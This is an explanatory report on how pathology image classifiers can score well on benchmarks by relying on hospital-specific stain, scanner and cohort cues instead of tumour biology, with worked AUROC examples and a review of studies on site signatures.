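# Benchmark accuracy and real-world reliability in AI pathology

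## How pathology classifiers work and how they are scored

Computational pathology is the analysis of digitised tissue by software. Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining thin, stained slices of the tumour under a microscope. Since hospitals began scanning these slides, researchers have trained neural networks on the scans, first to find tumour and later to predict what pathologists cannot normally determine from a slide, such as whether the tumour carries a particular gene mutation. Many of these classifiers score very well on test slides. Some of that success can come from features that are only correlated with the right answer in the available data, such as the tint of one hospital's stain or the general aggressiveness of the tumour. A classifier that depends on these features can fail on patients for whom the correlation does not hold.

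### From biopsy to score

For routine diagnosis, a laboratory preserves tissue by fixing it in formalin and embedding it in paraffin wax. The alternative, freezing, causes its own damage, such as ice crystals in the nuclei. A technician then cuts a section from the block (3 micrometres thick in the 2026 study *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*), mounts it on glass and stains it with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. Finally, a scanner photographs the glass to produce a whole-slide image. In that study, the images measured around 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, and each pixel covered an area of tissue about 0.24 micrometres across.

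Staining and scanning differ between hospitals. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) point out in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* that the colours vary with the recipe of the stain and the time the slide spends in it, and the scan varies with the scanner's calibration and resolution. The finished image therefore carries a site signature, a combination of properties that a model can use to identify the hospital the slide came from.

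An ordinary neural network can't process ten billion pixels at once, so software cuts the scan into tiles. *From Whole-slide Image to Biomarker Prediction* (El Nahhas, van Treeck and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical pipeline called STAMP. It works at a coarser resolution of 1.14 micrometres per pixel and cuts tiles of 224 by 224 pixels, so each tile covers a square of tissue about a quarter of a millimetre wide. A slide of the size above would give at most about 8,800 tiles, and fewer once the software has discarded the blank and blurred ones. The software can also shift the tiles' colours towards a common standard, which is called stain normalisation.

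Each tile then passes through a feature extractor, a network already trained on a large set of pathology images. STAMP's default extractor, CTransPath, was trained on 14 million tiles from 32,000 slides. It converts each tile into 768 numbers, called an embedding, and tiles that look similar should get similar numbers. (Its larger successors are called pathology foundation models, and their embeddings also contain hospital signatures.) This step uses no information about the biomarker. The later steps work from the embeddings instead of the pixels, so they can use only what the extractor has encoded, including stain tint.

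What remains is to pool thousands of embeddings into one score for the slide. The simplest way is to score every tile and take the average. Couture (2022), in *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E*, a review of the field, found that most recent work prefers attention. For each tile *i* the model computes a weight *aᵢ* from the embedding *hᵢ*, with the weights adding up to 1, and forms the weighted sum

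*z* = *a₁h₁* + *a₂h₂* + … + *aₙhₙ*

A last layer turns *z* into a score between 0 and 1. Training sets both this layer and the rule that produces the weights, so the model can put nearly all the weight on a few tiles. That flexibility may hurt performance on slides from other sources. Couture cites one comparison in which attention did well on slides from the original source, while plain averaging did better on slides from elsewhere. That comparison used an extractor trained on everyday photographs, so the result may not hold for extractors trained on tissue.

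### One label for a whole slide

The training data usually contain one label per slide or per patient, such as "tumour" or "no tumour", "mutation" or "no mutation", and the tiles that justify the label are not marked. Training on such labels is called weak supervision. Its most common form is multiple-instance learning, which treats each slide as a "bag" of tiles. In the standard version, described in *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* (2025), a bag is positive if at least one tile in it is positive.

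Researchers work this way partly because outlining every lesion on a slide takes an expert a long time. With most molecular biomarkers they also have no choice, because a pathologist can outline a tumour but usually cannot tell which regions of it are associated with a mutation. Proteins are the exception, because an antibody stain on the same or a neighbouring section shows where the protein is.

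The labels only loosely constrain what a classifier learns. In El Nahhas and colleagues' worked example, the training set has 444 patients and so 444 yes-or-no labels, while a single large slide can yield more than six million numbers (8,800 tiles with 768 numbers each). Training adjusts the model until its slide scores agree with the labels, and anything in the embeddings that differs between positive and negative slides helps. If two cues predict the label equally well, nothing in the labels favors the right one. El Nahhas and colleagues say that their protocol finds associations between tissue and biomarker and cannot establish causes. They advise users to look at a heatmap of the most influential tiles, in case the model has relied on dirt or pen marks. This is sensible, but it works only for cues that have a location, so a pink tint that covers every tile equally will not stand out.

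### What the models predict

Finding tumour is the most basic task. Subtyping assigns a tumour to one of the recognised types, as in *Development and Evaluation of a Deep Learning Model for Ovarian Cancer* (2026), and grading rates how abnormal the tumour looks. For all three tasks, a pathologist can check the model's answer by looking at the same slide.

Biomarker prediction is different, because the label comes from another test altogether. Four biomarkers come up again and again:

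- MSI, or microsatellite instability, is a build-up of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA. It occurs when a tumour has lost the ability to repair mismatched DNA, and it helps doctors decide who may benefit from immunotherapy.
- BRAF is a gene whose mutations can drive cell growth, and drugs exist against some of them.
- TP53 is a tumour-suppressor gene that is defective in a large share of cancers.
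- ER, the oestrogen receptor, is a protein whose presence in a breast cancer makes the patient a candidate for hormone-blocking drugs.

Laboratories find mutations by sequencing DNA and usually measure ER by immunohistochemistry (antibody staining). Couture argues for predicting these results from H&E because the tests are slow and expensive, some laboratories cannot run them, and a small biopsy may not leave enough tissue, whereas the H&E slide is routine. The idea is plausible, since pathologists knew before deep learning that colorectal tumours with MSI tend to be full of lymphocytes, a type of immune cell. The literature has grown, and *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers* (2026) covers 110 studies of digestive-tract and liver cancers alone. Pathologists cannot check these predictions directly on the H&E slide. If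 a model calls a tumour BRAF-mutant, they can sequence the tissue to learn whether the answer is right, but not what in the image produced it.

### Where the slides come from

Most of the biomarker studies in Couture's review rely on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), which the US National Cancer Institute and National Human Genome Research Institute set up to study the genetics of cancer. The slides were secondary to that purpose. *Pan-cancer diagnostic consensus through searching archival histopathology images using artificial intelligence* started with 30,072 of them and kept 17,425 frozen sections and 11,579 permanent ones after removing poor scans. Every TCGA sample has a code that identifies its source. In *Biased data, biased AI*, Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023) used the codes to trace 8,579 paraffin-embedded slides to 141 contributors, among them Memorial Sloan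 Kettering, MD Anderson, the Mayo Clinic and tissue suppliers such as Indivumed. Twenty-four contributors supplied more than 74% of the slides, and about 57 sent only one type of cancer. There is little record of how each contributor prepared and scanned its slides.

The Clinical Proteomic Tumor Analysis Consortium (CPTAC) is a smaller collection that matches slides to protein and gene measurements. *Deep learning integrates histopathology and proteogenomics at a pan-cancer level* used 2,217 tumour slides and 538 normal tissue slides from it, covering 657 patients and six cancer types. Researchers often train on TCGA and test on CPTAC, assuming the two are independent, but they appear to share at least one supplier, the company Cureline. *Roadmap for providing and leveraging annotated data by cytologists* lists Cureline among the suppliers of CPTAC's pancreatic cohort, and Dehkharghanian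 and colleagues count it among the 24 large contributors to TCGA.

Camelyon has a much clearer history. In *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*, Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018) describe collecting its slides from five Dutch centres so that others could build programs to find breast-cancer metastases in lymph nodes. Radboud University Medical Center gave 449 slides and the Utrecht University Medical Center 350; Rijnstate Hospital, Canisius-Wilhelmina Hospital and the laboratory LabPON gave 200 each. Experts checked the labels against the slides and used an antibody stain where they were unsure from H&E alone. Utrecht and LabPON each used their own scanner, but Radboud scanned the Rijnstate and Canisius slides on the same machine as its own, so any visible difference among those three centres must come from something other than the scanner model.

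### Test sets and scores

A model can memorise its training slides, so researchers test it on different slides. They fit the model on a training set, choose its settings on a validation set and report the result on a test set. When data are scarce, they use cross-validation. They divide the patients into, say, five groups or "folds", train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once. This produces five models, and the reported figure is usually the average of their scores.

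If the folds are random, slides from the same hospital end up in both the training and test sets. Ordinary cross-validation is therefore an in-distribution test, because the held-out cases come from the same sources as the training data. External validation uses cases from hospitals or cohorts that contributed nothing to training.

The scores themselves are simple. Five invented patients are enough to show how they work.

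| Patient | Biomarker, by laboratory test | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | positive | 0.9 |
| B | negative | 0.7 |
| C | positive | 0.6 |
| D | negative | 0.4 |
| E | negative | 0.2 |

Suppose the hospital treats any score above 0.5 as positive. Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that the model classifies as positive, here A and C, so 2 out of 2. Specificity is the share of actual negatives that it classifies as negative, here D and E but not B, so 2 out of 3. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers sensitivity to 1 out of 2 and raises specificity to 3 out of 3. The same model can therefore have quite different sensitivities depending on the threshold.

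AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. The two positives, A and C, and the three negatives, B, D and E, form six pairs. A outranks all three negatives, and C outranks D and E but not B, so the positive scores higher in five of the six pairs and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. The same number is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, which gives the measure its name. Random guessing gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

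El Nahhas and colleagues trained STAMP to detect MSI in colorectal cancer. Five-fold cross-validation on TCGA gave a mean AUROC of 0.84. They then trained a final model on all the TCGA patients and tested it on 105 patients from CPTAC, where it reached 0.85. They concluded that the model had learned features that generalise. The results show that whatever the model uses is present in both collections, although the CPTAC sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.74 to 0.94.

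### Shortcuts, and three kinds of cue

The general problem was known before it was studied in pathology. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases from across machine learning and defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a network was trained to tell stars from moons using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its performance fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned position rather than shape. In a medical example, a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays did surprisingly badly at new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token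 visible on the scan, and could make a fair guess at the diagnosis from that because pneumonia was far more common at some hospitals than at others.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that fails on different data. That is a little too narrow for biomarkers, where a misleading cue may keep working at one hospital after another. This report uses a wider definition, in which a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the available data but is not the property the model is meant to detect. Under this definition, a pathology model can draw on three kinds of cue.

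A classifier that predicts a biomarker from a tissue image may use the target biology, meaning the biomarker's own effect on the tissue. It may also use correlated biology, meaning the real effects of some other feature of the tumour. Couture describes a breast cancer model for homologous recombination deficiency, a DNA-repair defect, whose performance dropped significantly once the researchers corrected for the tumour's molecular subtype, so it had partly been predicting the subtype. A classifier may also use technical marks, such as stain colour, scanner noise and image compression, which have no biological content.

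It is not always easy to separate a classifier's target from correlated biology. An ER classifier in Couture's review had learned to use tissue resembling lymphocytes, and few people could say with confidence how much of that is an effect of the receptor and how much only occurs alongside it. Biology is much easier to distinguish from technical marks, yet press coverage tends to confuse the two. In March 2026 a University of Warwick press release, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, announced a large study of biomarker models and warned of "visual shortcuts rather than true biology". Its main example was a model that predicts BRAF mutations from signs of MSI, which is true biology, though distinct from BRAF. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) went further and wrote of "unrelated variables". The headline of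 AZoLifeSciences' *Study Warns AI Often Predicts Gene Mutations by Looking at Unrelated Traits* (2026) makes the same mistake, since traits unrelated to a mutation would be no use for predicting it.

The two kinds of shortcut fail under different conditions, so they need different tests. A model that depends on stain colour is likely to make errors on slides from a laboratory that stains differently, so a test at new hospitals has a fair chance of exposing it. A BRAF model that depends on MSI can pass that test, because BRAF mutations and MSI tend to occur together at new hospitals too, and still misclassify patients who have one without the other.

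## How a slide reveals the hospital it came from

A hospital's signature builds up as its staff make the slide, starting with fixation. The damage from freezing makes frozen sections easy to tell from paraffin-embedded ones. Even among paraffin slides, laboratories differ in how long the tissue waits before going into formalin and how long it stays there, and both affect how well the cells keep their shape. It is hard to say how much of the signature comes from fixation, because the main studies compared finished slides.

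Researchers have studied the next step, cutting, more closely. Laboratories choose their own section thickness, usually between 2 and 5 micrometres. *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging* gives the usual target as 3 to 4 micrometres in Japan and 4 to 5 in the United States. In *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*, Shah, Polónia and colleagues (2025) took normal thyroid tissue from 16 patients and cut each block at eight thicknesses from 0.5 to 10 micrometres. To isolate the effect of thickness, one technician cut every section on one machine, and the laboratory stained all the slides in a single batch and scanned them on one scanner. Thicker sections were darker, and the texture inside their nuclei was more uniform. Their nuclei also measured larger, up to a thickness of about 4 micrometres, probably because a thicker slice is more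 likely to include a nucleus at its widest point. Many of these changes occurred outside the range that laboratories use, though. Compared with 3-micrometre sections, nuclear texture differed significantly at 5 micrometres but not at 2 or 4, while the brightness of the nuclei differed at both 2 and 5.

Staining adds more variation. Dunn, Brettle and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology*, measured this with a small disc of absorbent film stuck to a slide. The film's uptake of dye rose linearly with staining time, from 15 seconds to 6 minutes. They then put the film through three staining machines of the same model in one clinical laboratory, all running the same protocol. Over five days, the film's total absorbance varied by 23 to 30% within each machine (the standard deviation as a share of the mean). Tissue probably varies less, because the film gave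 noisier readings than liver tissue on the same slides. Day-to-day variation within a laboratory makes its slides harder to recognise, so a model needs differences that persist to identify the hospital, such as the stain recipe or the balance of haematoxylin and eosin that local pathologists prefer. *Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project* lists that preference among the causes of variation, and notes that the field still has no universally accepted objective standard for a good stain.

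The scanner changes the colours again. *Stain Normalization of Histopathological Images Based on Deep Learning* reports that when a set of slides was scanned on two machines, the Aperio images had an overall pink hue and the Hamamatsu images were more purple. Scanners also add noise, which Dehkharghanian and colleagues made visible by stretching the contrast of blank background. Software then compresses the image, often as a JPEG, which saves space by discarding fine detail. Howard and colleagues cite an earlier study in which JPEG quality strongly confounded classification in TCGA. They did not test compression themselves, and they concede that it may vary between hospitals along with the stain, so some apparent effects of staining could be due to compression.

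Pathologists sometimes draw on the glass, and the pen marks show up in the scan as a cruder clue to a slide's origin. In *Efficient deep neural networks for cancer detection on histopathology*, Socolovsky, López and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,300 colorectal slides from northern Israel and found pen marks on 35% of the slides with tumour and 26% of the normal ones. They found none on 1,349 colorectal slides from TCGA. A model could therefore use ink to identify the collection and, where pathologists mark mainly tumours, to predict the diagnosis. Socolovsky and colleagues judged the nine-point gap too small to worry about, since both groups contained plenty of marked slides. They seem to have been right, because their classifier reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the unmarked TCGA slides.

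Hospitals also treat different patients, so part of the signature is real biology. *How to learn with intentional mistakes* compares two contributors to TCGA's ovarian cancer collection and finds that patients from one were younger at diagnosis and lived longer. The slides also differed in quality, which the paper suggests may be linked to age. The tissue around an ovary's cells gains collagen and loses elastin with age, so it may cut differently and produce uneven or cracked sections. What looks like careless preparation could therefore come from a difference between patients.

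### Colour and texture as numbers

Image analysts describe these differences with two families of statistics. First-order statistics summarise the pixel values regardless of position, so they would stay the same if all the pixels in a slide were shuffled. They include the average red, green and blue in an image, the spread of each colour and how lopsided its distribution is.

Second-order statistics depend on how the pixels are arranged. The usual ones are Haralick features, which start from a grey version of the image and a table *P*. The entry *Pᵢⱼ* is the share of neighbouring pixel pairs in which one pixel has grey level *i* and the other has grey level *j*. One feature is contrast, the average squared difference between neighbours:

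contrast = Σ *Pᵢⱼ* (*i* − *j*)²

Another texture measure is the angular second moment, Σ *Pᵢⱼ*², which is high when a few combinations of grey levels account for most of the pixel pairs, as in a smooth patch.

Two 4 by 4 images that each have eight black pixels (level 0) and eight white ones (level 1) have identical first-order statistics, but their contrast can differ. If the left half of an image is black and the right half white, only one of the three pairs of horizontal neighbours in each row differs, so the contrast is 1/3. In a chessboard pattern, every pair differs and the contrast is 1.

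Howard and colleagues calculated both the colour and the texture statistics for 888 breast cancer slides from 14 contributors to TCGA, and every statistic differed between contributors. They measured these differences with the F-statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. Stain normalisation reduced it for some colour statistics, but it remained higher for every texture statistic than for any colour statistic.

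Common normalisation methods apply one colour rule to every pixel of an image. Reinhard's method, for example, shifts and stretches the colour channels until their averages and spreads match those of a reference image. That can turn a pink slide purple and make all the differences between neighbouring pixels larger or smaller. But it can't sharpen a blurred nucleus, separate overlapping cells in a thick section or restore detail lost to compression.

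However, Howard and colleagues point out that texture is also closely associated with tumour biology, and they think a model probably needs texture. They measured it at a coarse 5 micrometres per pixel, at which a nucleus is a couple of pixels across. Some of the difference in texture between hospitals may therefore come from the tumours themselves.

### Training a network to name the hospital

The founding study of site signatures, this same 2021 paper by Howard and colleagues, covered more than 3,000 patients in six TCGA cohorts: breast, colorectal, kidney, head and neck, and two types of lung cancer. For each cohort, they trained a network to identify the hospital that had sent each slide. They gave the network only tiles from inside the tumour, which a pathologist had outlined to keep ink and other debris from affecting the results. Every hospital had slides in both the training and the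 test folds.

Because the task has many possible answers, the AUROC for each cancer type is the average of the AUROCs for distinguishing each hospital from all the others. These averages ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer.

The network might have been detecting differences between the hospitals' patients rather than in how the hospitals prepared slides. To test this, Howard and colleagues trained another network to predict the hospital from clinical variables alone, such as age, ancestry and tumour stage. Its AUROC averaged 0.623, ranging from 0.511 in squamous lung cancer to 0.781 in colorectal cancer. The recorded differences between patients therefore explain little of the result, though unrecorded ones could explain more.

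They also repeated the experiment with several kinds of stain normalisation. The average AUROC fell but stayed above 0.850 in every cohort with every method. Turning the images grey caused the largest drops. Colour evidently helps a network recognise a hospital, but it can still do so without colour. In the breast cohort, Christiana Healthcare was the easiest contributor to separate from the rest, both before and after normalisation.

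### Stain against biology

Howard and colleagues built an artificial signature to compare technical and biological causes directly. They used breast cancer slides from a single hospital, the University of Pittsburgh, so that preparation and scanning would vary as little as possible. They assembled groups of 69 patients and trained a network to pick out 23 target patients in each group. The other 46 all had ER-positive tumours and unaltered slides.

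The researchers could then vary two things independently. The first was the share of target patients with ER-negative tumours, from 0 to 100%. Networks can detect ER status fairly easily from H&E, so this stood in for a real difference between two hospitals' patients. The second was the share of target slides with an artificial stain change, which raised hue, saturation and brightness by up to 5%. When both shares are zero, the target patients are no different from the rest, so the network has nothing to learn.

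Without the artificial stain, the network got steadily better at finding the target patients as more of them had ER-negative tumours. This relationship disappeared as more of the target slides received the artificial stain, because the stain was enough to identify them. When every target slide had it, the AUROC was 1.00. Greyscale normalisation, the most effective method, only lowered the AUROC to 0.934, perhaps because the artificial stain also changed brightness, which a grey image keeps.

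Howard and colleagues noticed that these figures resemble those for real hospitals, and they concluded that technical differences are the main reason networks can recognise a hospital. The simulation shows most firmly that a colour change of a few per cent can outweigh a biological difference as visible as ER status. It is weaker evidence about real hospitals' signatures, because the researchers chose the size of the change and other mixtures of causes could produce similar AUROCs. Still, the clinical variables predicted the hospital so poorly that the technical explanation seems the better one.

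In the same year, Schmitt, Maron and colleagues (2021) studied real differences instead of simulated ones in *Hidden Variables in Deep Learning Digital Pathology*. They used 427 melanoma slides, one per patient, from five German institutions, and trained separate networks to detect four variables that a diagnostic model should not use. To test whether a network could detect the scanner, they scanned 54 slides on both a Zeiss and a Hamamatsu machine and matched the resolution. The network identified the scanner every time. To test whether a network could detect the institution, they used slides from four sources, all scanned on the same type of machine. The network still averaged 97.9% accuracy across the four, compared with about 25% for guessing.

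Schmitt and colleagues attribute that second result to slide preparation. This is likely, but the patients may have differed too. In another of their tests, a network separated patients aged 48 or under from those over 78 with 87.5% accuracy. (Skin changes a good deal with age, so other organs may not show this as clearly.)

The fourth variable was the year of preparation, which was easier to detect at some laboratories than at others. A network could tell slides made in 2015 from those made in 2017 with 83.5% accuracy at Kiel but only 56.1% at Heidelberg, compared with 50% expected by chance. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that slides age gradually, whereas a new staining protocol changes their appearance all at once. One hospital may therefore have several signatures over the years. Some of the test sets had as few as ten slides per class, so the exact percentages are less reliable than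 the general pattern.

### Networks that nobody trained to find the hospital

Dehkharghanian and colleagues tested whether networks built for other purposes also capture information about the hospital. They compared two networks with the same architecture. DenseNet121 had learned to classify everyday photographs, with no medical images in its training data. KimiaNet had learned to classify 30 types of cancer from TCGA slides. The researchers ran tiles from their TCGA slides through each network and kept the 1,024 numbers it produced for each tile. They then trained a small classifier to identify the contributor from those numbers, without altering the large networks.

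| Source of the features | Accuracy, 24 largest contributors | Accuracy, smaller contributors |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 (everyday photographs) | 70% | 53% |
| KimiaNet (cancer types) | 86% | 75% |

The DenseNet result means that general-purpose visual features are enough to pick up the signature. Slides from the supplier Indivumed, which have a similar purplish tint whatever the organ, were almost perfectly recognisable. The higher KimiaNet figures are more worrying. KimiaNet was trained to classify cancer types, not to identify hospitals, yet that training made the hospital easier to identify. This suggests that hospital cues had helped it to classify cancers, which was certainly possible because many contributors sent only one type of cancer.

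KimiaNet's features might reveal the hospital more accurately because they distinguish cancers better and hospitals send different cancers. Dehkharghanian and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within each cancer type, and KimiaNet's features still gave higher accuracy in all 30, by 14% on average. That largely rules out cancer type as the explanation, but a network trained on tissue could also capture every property of tissue in more detail, useful or not. The fact that a classifier can identify the hospital from KimiaNet's features doesn't prove that KimiaNet relied on that information for diagnosis.

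Dehkharghanian and colleagues' image-search experiment comes closer to showing practical harm, because it involved no training to recognise hospitals. Image search takes one slide and finds the slides with the most similar features, so that a pathologist can compare cases. The researchers searched among 40 prostate cancer slides, 10 of which came from the University of Pittsburgh. For each of those 10, they retrieved the five closest matches, making 50 results. If the hospital made no difference, roughly a quarter of the results would have come from Pittsburgh (the paper puts the expected number at around 10), but 43 did. A pathologist using this tool to find similar tumours would mostly have got slides from the same hospital. Similarities among Pittsburgh's patients may explain some of this, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

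These networks are old, but *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) reports the same problem in newer foundation models, which encode a slide's source more strongly than attributes such as disease status.

### When the signature becomes a shortcut

Recognising the hospital helps a model predict a label only if the label is more common at some hospitals than at others. Suppose two hospitals contribute 100 patients each. If half the tumours at both are positive for some biomarker, a model that recognises only the hospital can do no better than guess. If 80% are positive at the first hospital and 20% at the second, the model can be right 80% of the time by calling every tumour from the first positive and every tumour from the second negative.

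TCGA often meets this condition. Howard and colleagues compared breast cancer patients across all hospitals that contributed at least 20 slides. ER status, TP53 mutations, molecular subtype and progression within three years all varied significantly between hospitals, as did age, ancestry and the other demographic variables. Tumour stage varied by hospital in all six cancer cohorts. With around a thousand breast cancer patients, even fairly modest differences can be statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't show how much a model could gain from them.

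Some of the differences between contributors are large, however. ILSBio and Christiana were the only two where the disease had progressed within three years in most of the breast cancer patients. Christiana's slides were also the ones the network recognised most easily. A model trained to predict progression could therefore learn that slides that look like Christiana's usually mean a bad outcome, and it would often be right about Christiana's patients without having learned anything about their tumours. Mutations in the BRCA genes correlate poorly with the contributor, so recognising the contributor would do little to help a model predict them.

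The problem also arises when researchers assemble their own data. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a study protocol for prostate biopsies, combines cohorts whose patients were selected in different ways, so the mix of cancer grades differs between them. Slides from some of the cohorts were also scanned on different scanners. A model could learn to associate the look of one scanner's images with high-grade cancer. Its score will then be too high on validation data that contain the same association, and it will perform poorly on data that don't.

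## Why accuracy scores cannot separate biology from shortcuts

Accuracy and AUROC compare the model's scores with the correct labels and do not use the slides themselves. Accuracy is the share of cases that fall on the correct side of the threshold, and AUROC is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive case scores higher. Two models that rank the cases equally well get the same AUROC, even if one responds to the tumour and the other to the scanner.

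Testing on unseen slides does not reveal whether a model relies on shortcuts if researchers pick the test slides at random. A random split gives the test set roughly the same mix of hospitals and labels as the training set. If 80% of the purplish slides in the training set are positive, about 80% of those in the test set will be too. The test can expose a model that has memorised its training slides, but not one that uses purple colour to predict a positive label.

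### A worked example with two hospitals

If the two hospitals in the earlier example each contribute 1,000 slides, Hospital A, where 80% of tumours are positive, sends 800 positive slides and 200 negative ones. Hospital B, where 20% are positive, sends 200 positive slides and 800 negative ones. Hospital A's stain also has a recognisable tint.

The "hospital model" detects only the tint. It gives one point to every slide from A and none to any slide from B. A random positive comes from A with probability 0.8, and a random negative comes from B with the same probability, so the positive scores higher in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs. In another 32% of pairs, both slides come from the same hospital and tie. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80.

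The "biological model" ignores the tint and detects a real sign of the biomarker, which appears in 80% of positive tumours and 20% of negative ones at both hospitals. By the same arithmetic, its AUROC is also 0.80. Both models classify 80% of the slides correctly, so nobody could tell from these results which one responds to the tumour.

A network can also use both cues. Suppose a "combined model" gives one point for the tint and one for the biological sign, and the cues are independent given the label. This means that the sign is equally common in positive tumours at A and B, and the same holds for negative tumours.

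| Points from the combined model | Share of positive slides | Share of negative slides |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 4% |
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 0 | 4% | 64% |

A random positive now outscores a random negative in about 82% of pairs and ties in about 15%, which gives an AUROC of 0.896, or about 0.90. Anyone who chooses models by this benchmark will prefer the one that uses the shortcut. (Accuracy does not improve. It stays at 80% whether the threshold is one point or two.)

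If the association reverses, so that A has 20% positive tumours and B has 80%, the biological model still scores 0.80, but the hospital model falls to 0.20, which is worse than guessing. The combined model now gives positives and negatives the same distribution of points, so its AUROC is 0.50. It detects the biological sign as well as before, but the tint cancels it out. A complete reversal is an extreme case, but even if the tint merely stopped predicting the label, the combined model would score 0.725, still below the biological model.

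### Pairs from the same hospital and pairs from different hospitals

AUROC is an average over pairs, so it is possible to split it by where the pairs come from. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, prove this for any division of the data into groups. A shorter version appears in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a paper about AI agents. Applied to hospitals, it is

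pooled AUROC = *w* × AUROC(same hospital) + (1 − *w*) × AUROC(different hospitals)

where *w* is the share of positive-negative pairs in which both slides come from the same hospital.

The example has 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 pairs. Hospital A supplies 800 × 200 = 160,000 same-hospital pairs and Hospital B supplies another 160,000, so *w* is 0.32. The hospital model ties on all of them, for an AUROC of 0.50. Of the other 680,000 pairs, it ranks 640,000 correctly (a positive from A against a negative from B) and 40,000 wrongly, for an AUROC of about 0.94. The weighted average of the two is the overall AUROC of 0.80.

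| Model | Same hospital (32% of pairs) | Different hospitals (68%) | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital model | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Biological model | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Combined model | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The combined model is no better than the biological one at ranking patients within a hospital. Its whole advantage comes from comparing patients at hospital A with patients at hospital B, which a doctor at A never has to do when deciding whom to send for sequencing.

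Biostatisticians' standard remedy is a centre-adjusted AUROC, which averages the AUROCs calculated within each centre, weighted by the centre's share of positive cases. Meisner, Parikh and Kerr (2019), in *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization*, prefer it to a pooled AUROC, which lets the medical centre influence how well a test appears to work. The centre-adjusted AUROC is 0.50 for the hospital model and 0.80 for each of the other two.

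The way AUROC is calculated across hospitals can affect how real models compare. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) tested classifiers of stomach slides at five hospitals, holding out each hospital in turn. Two of the methods did not differ significantly in AUROC averaged across hospitals, but one had an AUROC about 0.009 higher on all the slides pooled together.

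The gap between pooled and within-hospital scores can be much larger. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, where 1.2% did. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. AUROC compares pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without. The published prevalences imply that about a quarter of these pairs came from the same hospital, so the network's AUROC on pairs from different hospitals must have been about 0.98.

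The same network scored 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals, which supplied no training data. That is well below 0.931 but slightly above its score within either of the two hospitals it was trained on. Most of the drop seems to come from losing the easy cross-hospital pairs, not from any special difficulty with Indiana's X-rays.

Zech and colleagues then varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on test cases from those hospitals and 0.732 on cases from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The rise is clear, but the fall is less certain because only 39 of Indiana's X-rays showed pneumonia.

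Pathology researchers can make a similar check before they train a model. Howard and colleagues recommend reporting how the outcome varies between contributing hospitals. With the outcome counts for each hospital, anyone can calculate the AUROC of a model that predicts from the hospital alone and see how much of the reported score it could account for.

### A good AUROC with a useless threshold

Even the within-hospital AUROC can fail to reveal a shortcut, since it is the same for the combined and biological models. Suppose a third hospital adopts the combined model and none of its slides have A's tint. No slide there can receive the tint point, but the order of the slides still depends on the biological sign. An external validation would report a reassuring AUROC of 0.80.

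But if the developers had set the threshold at two points, no slide at the new hospital could reach it, so the model would classify every patient as negative. AUROC cannot show this failure, because it stays the same when every score drops by the same amount.

The problem was already present in the original data. With a threshold of two points, the combined model has a pooled sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 96%. All 640 positives it detects come from A, where its sensitivity is 80%, and it misses all 200 positives at B. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for each hospital would have exposed this. A threshold of one point would work at B and at the new hospital, but the model would then classify every slide at A as positive. Hospitals can have trouble with thresholds in practice too.

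### Why more data and good calibration do not help

A larger test set reduces random error. With 2,000 test slides, the 95% confidence interval for the hospital model's AUROC runs from about 0.78 to 0.82. With 200,000 slides from the same two hospitals, it would run from about 0.798 to 0.802. The narrower interval gives a more precise estimate of how well the tint predicts the label at A and B, but no information about a third hospital or about whether the model uses the tint.

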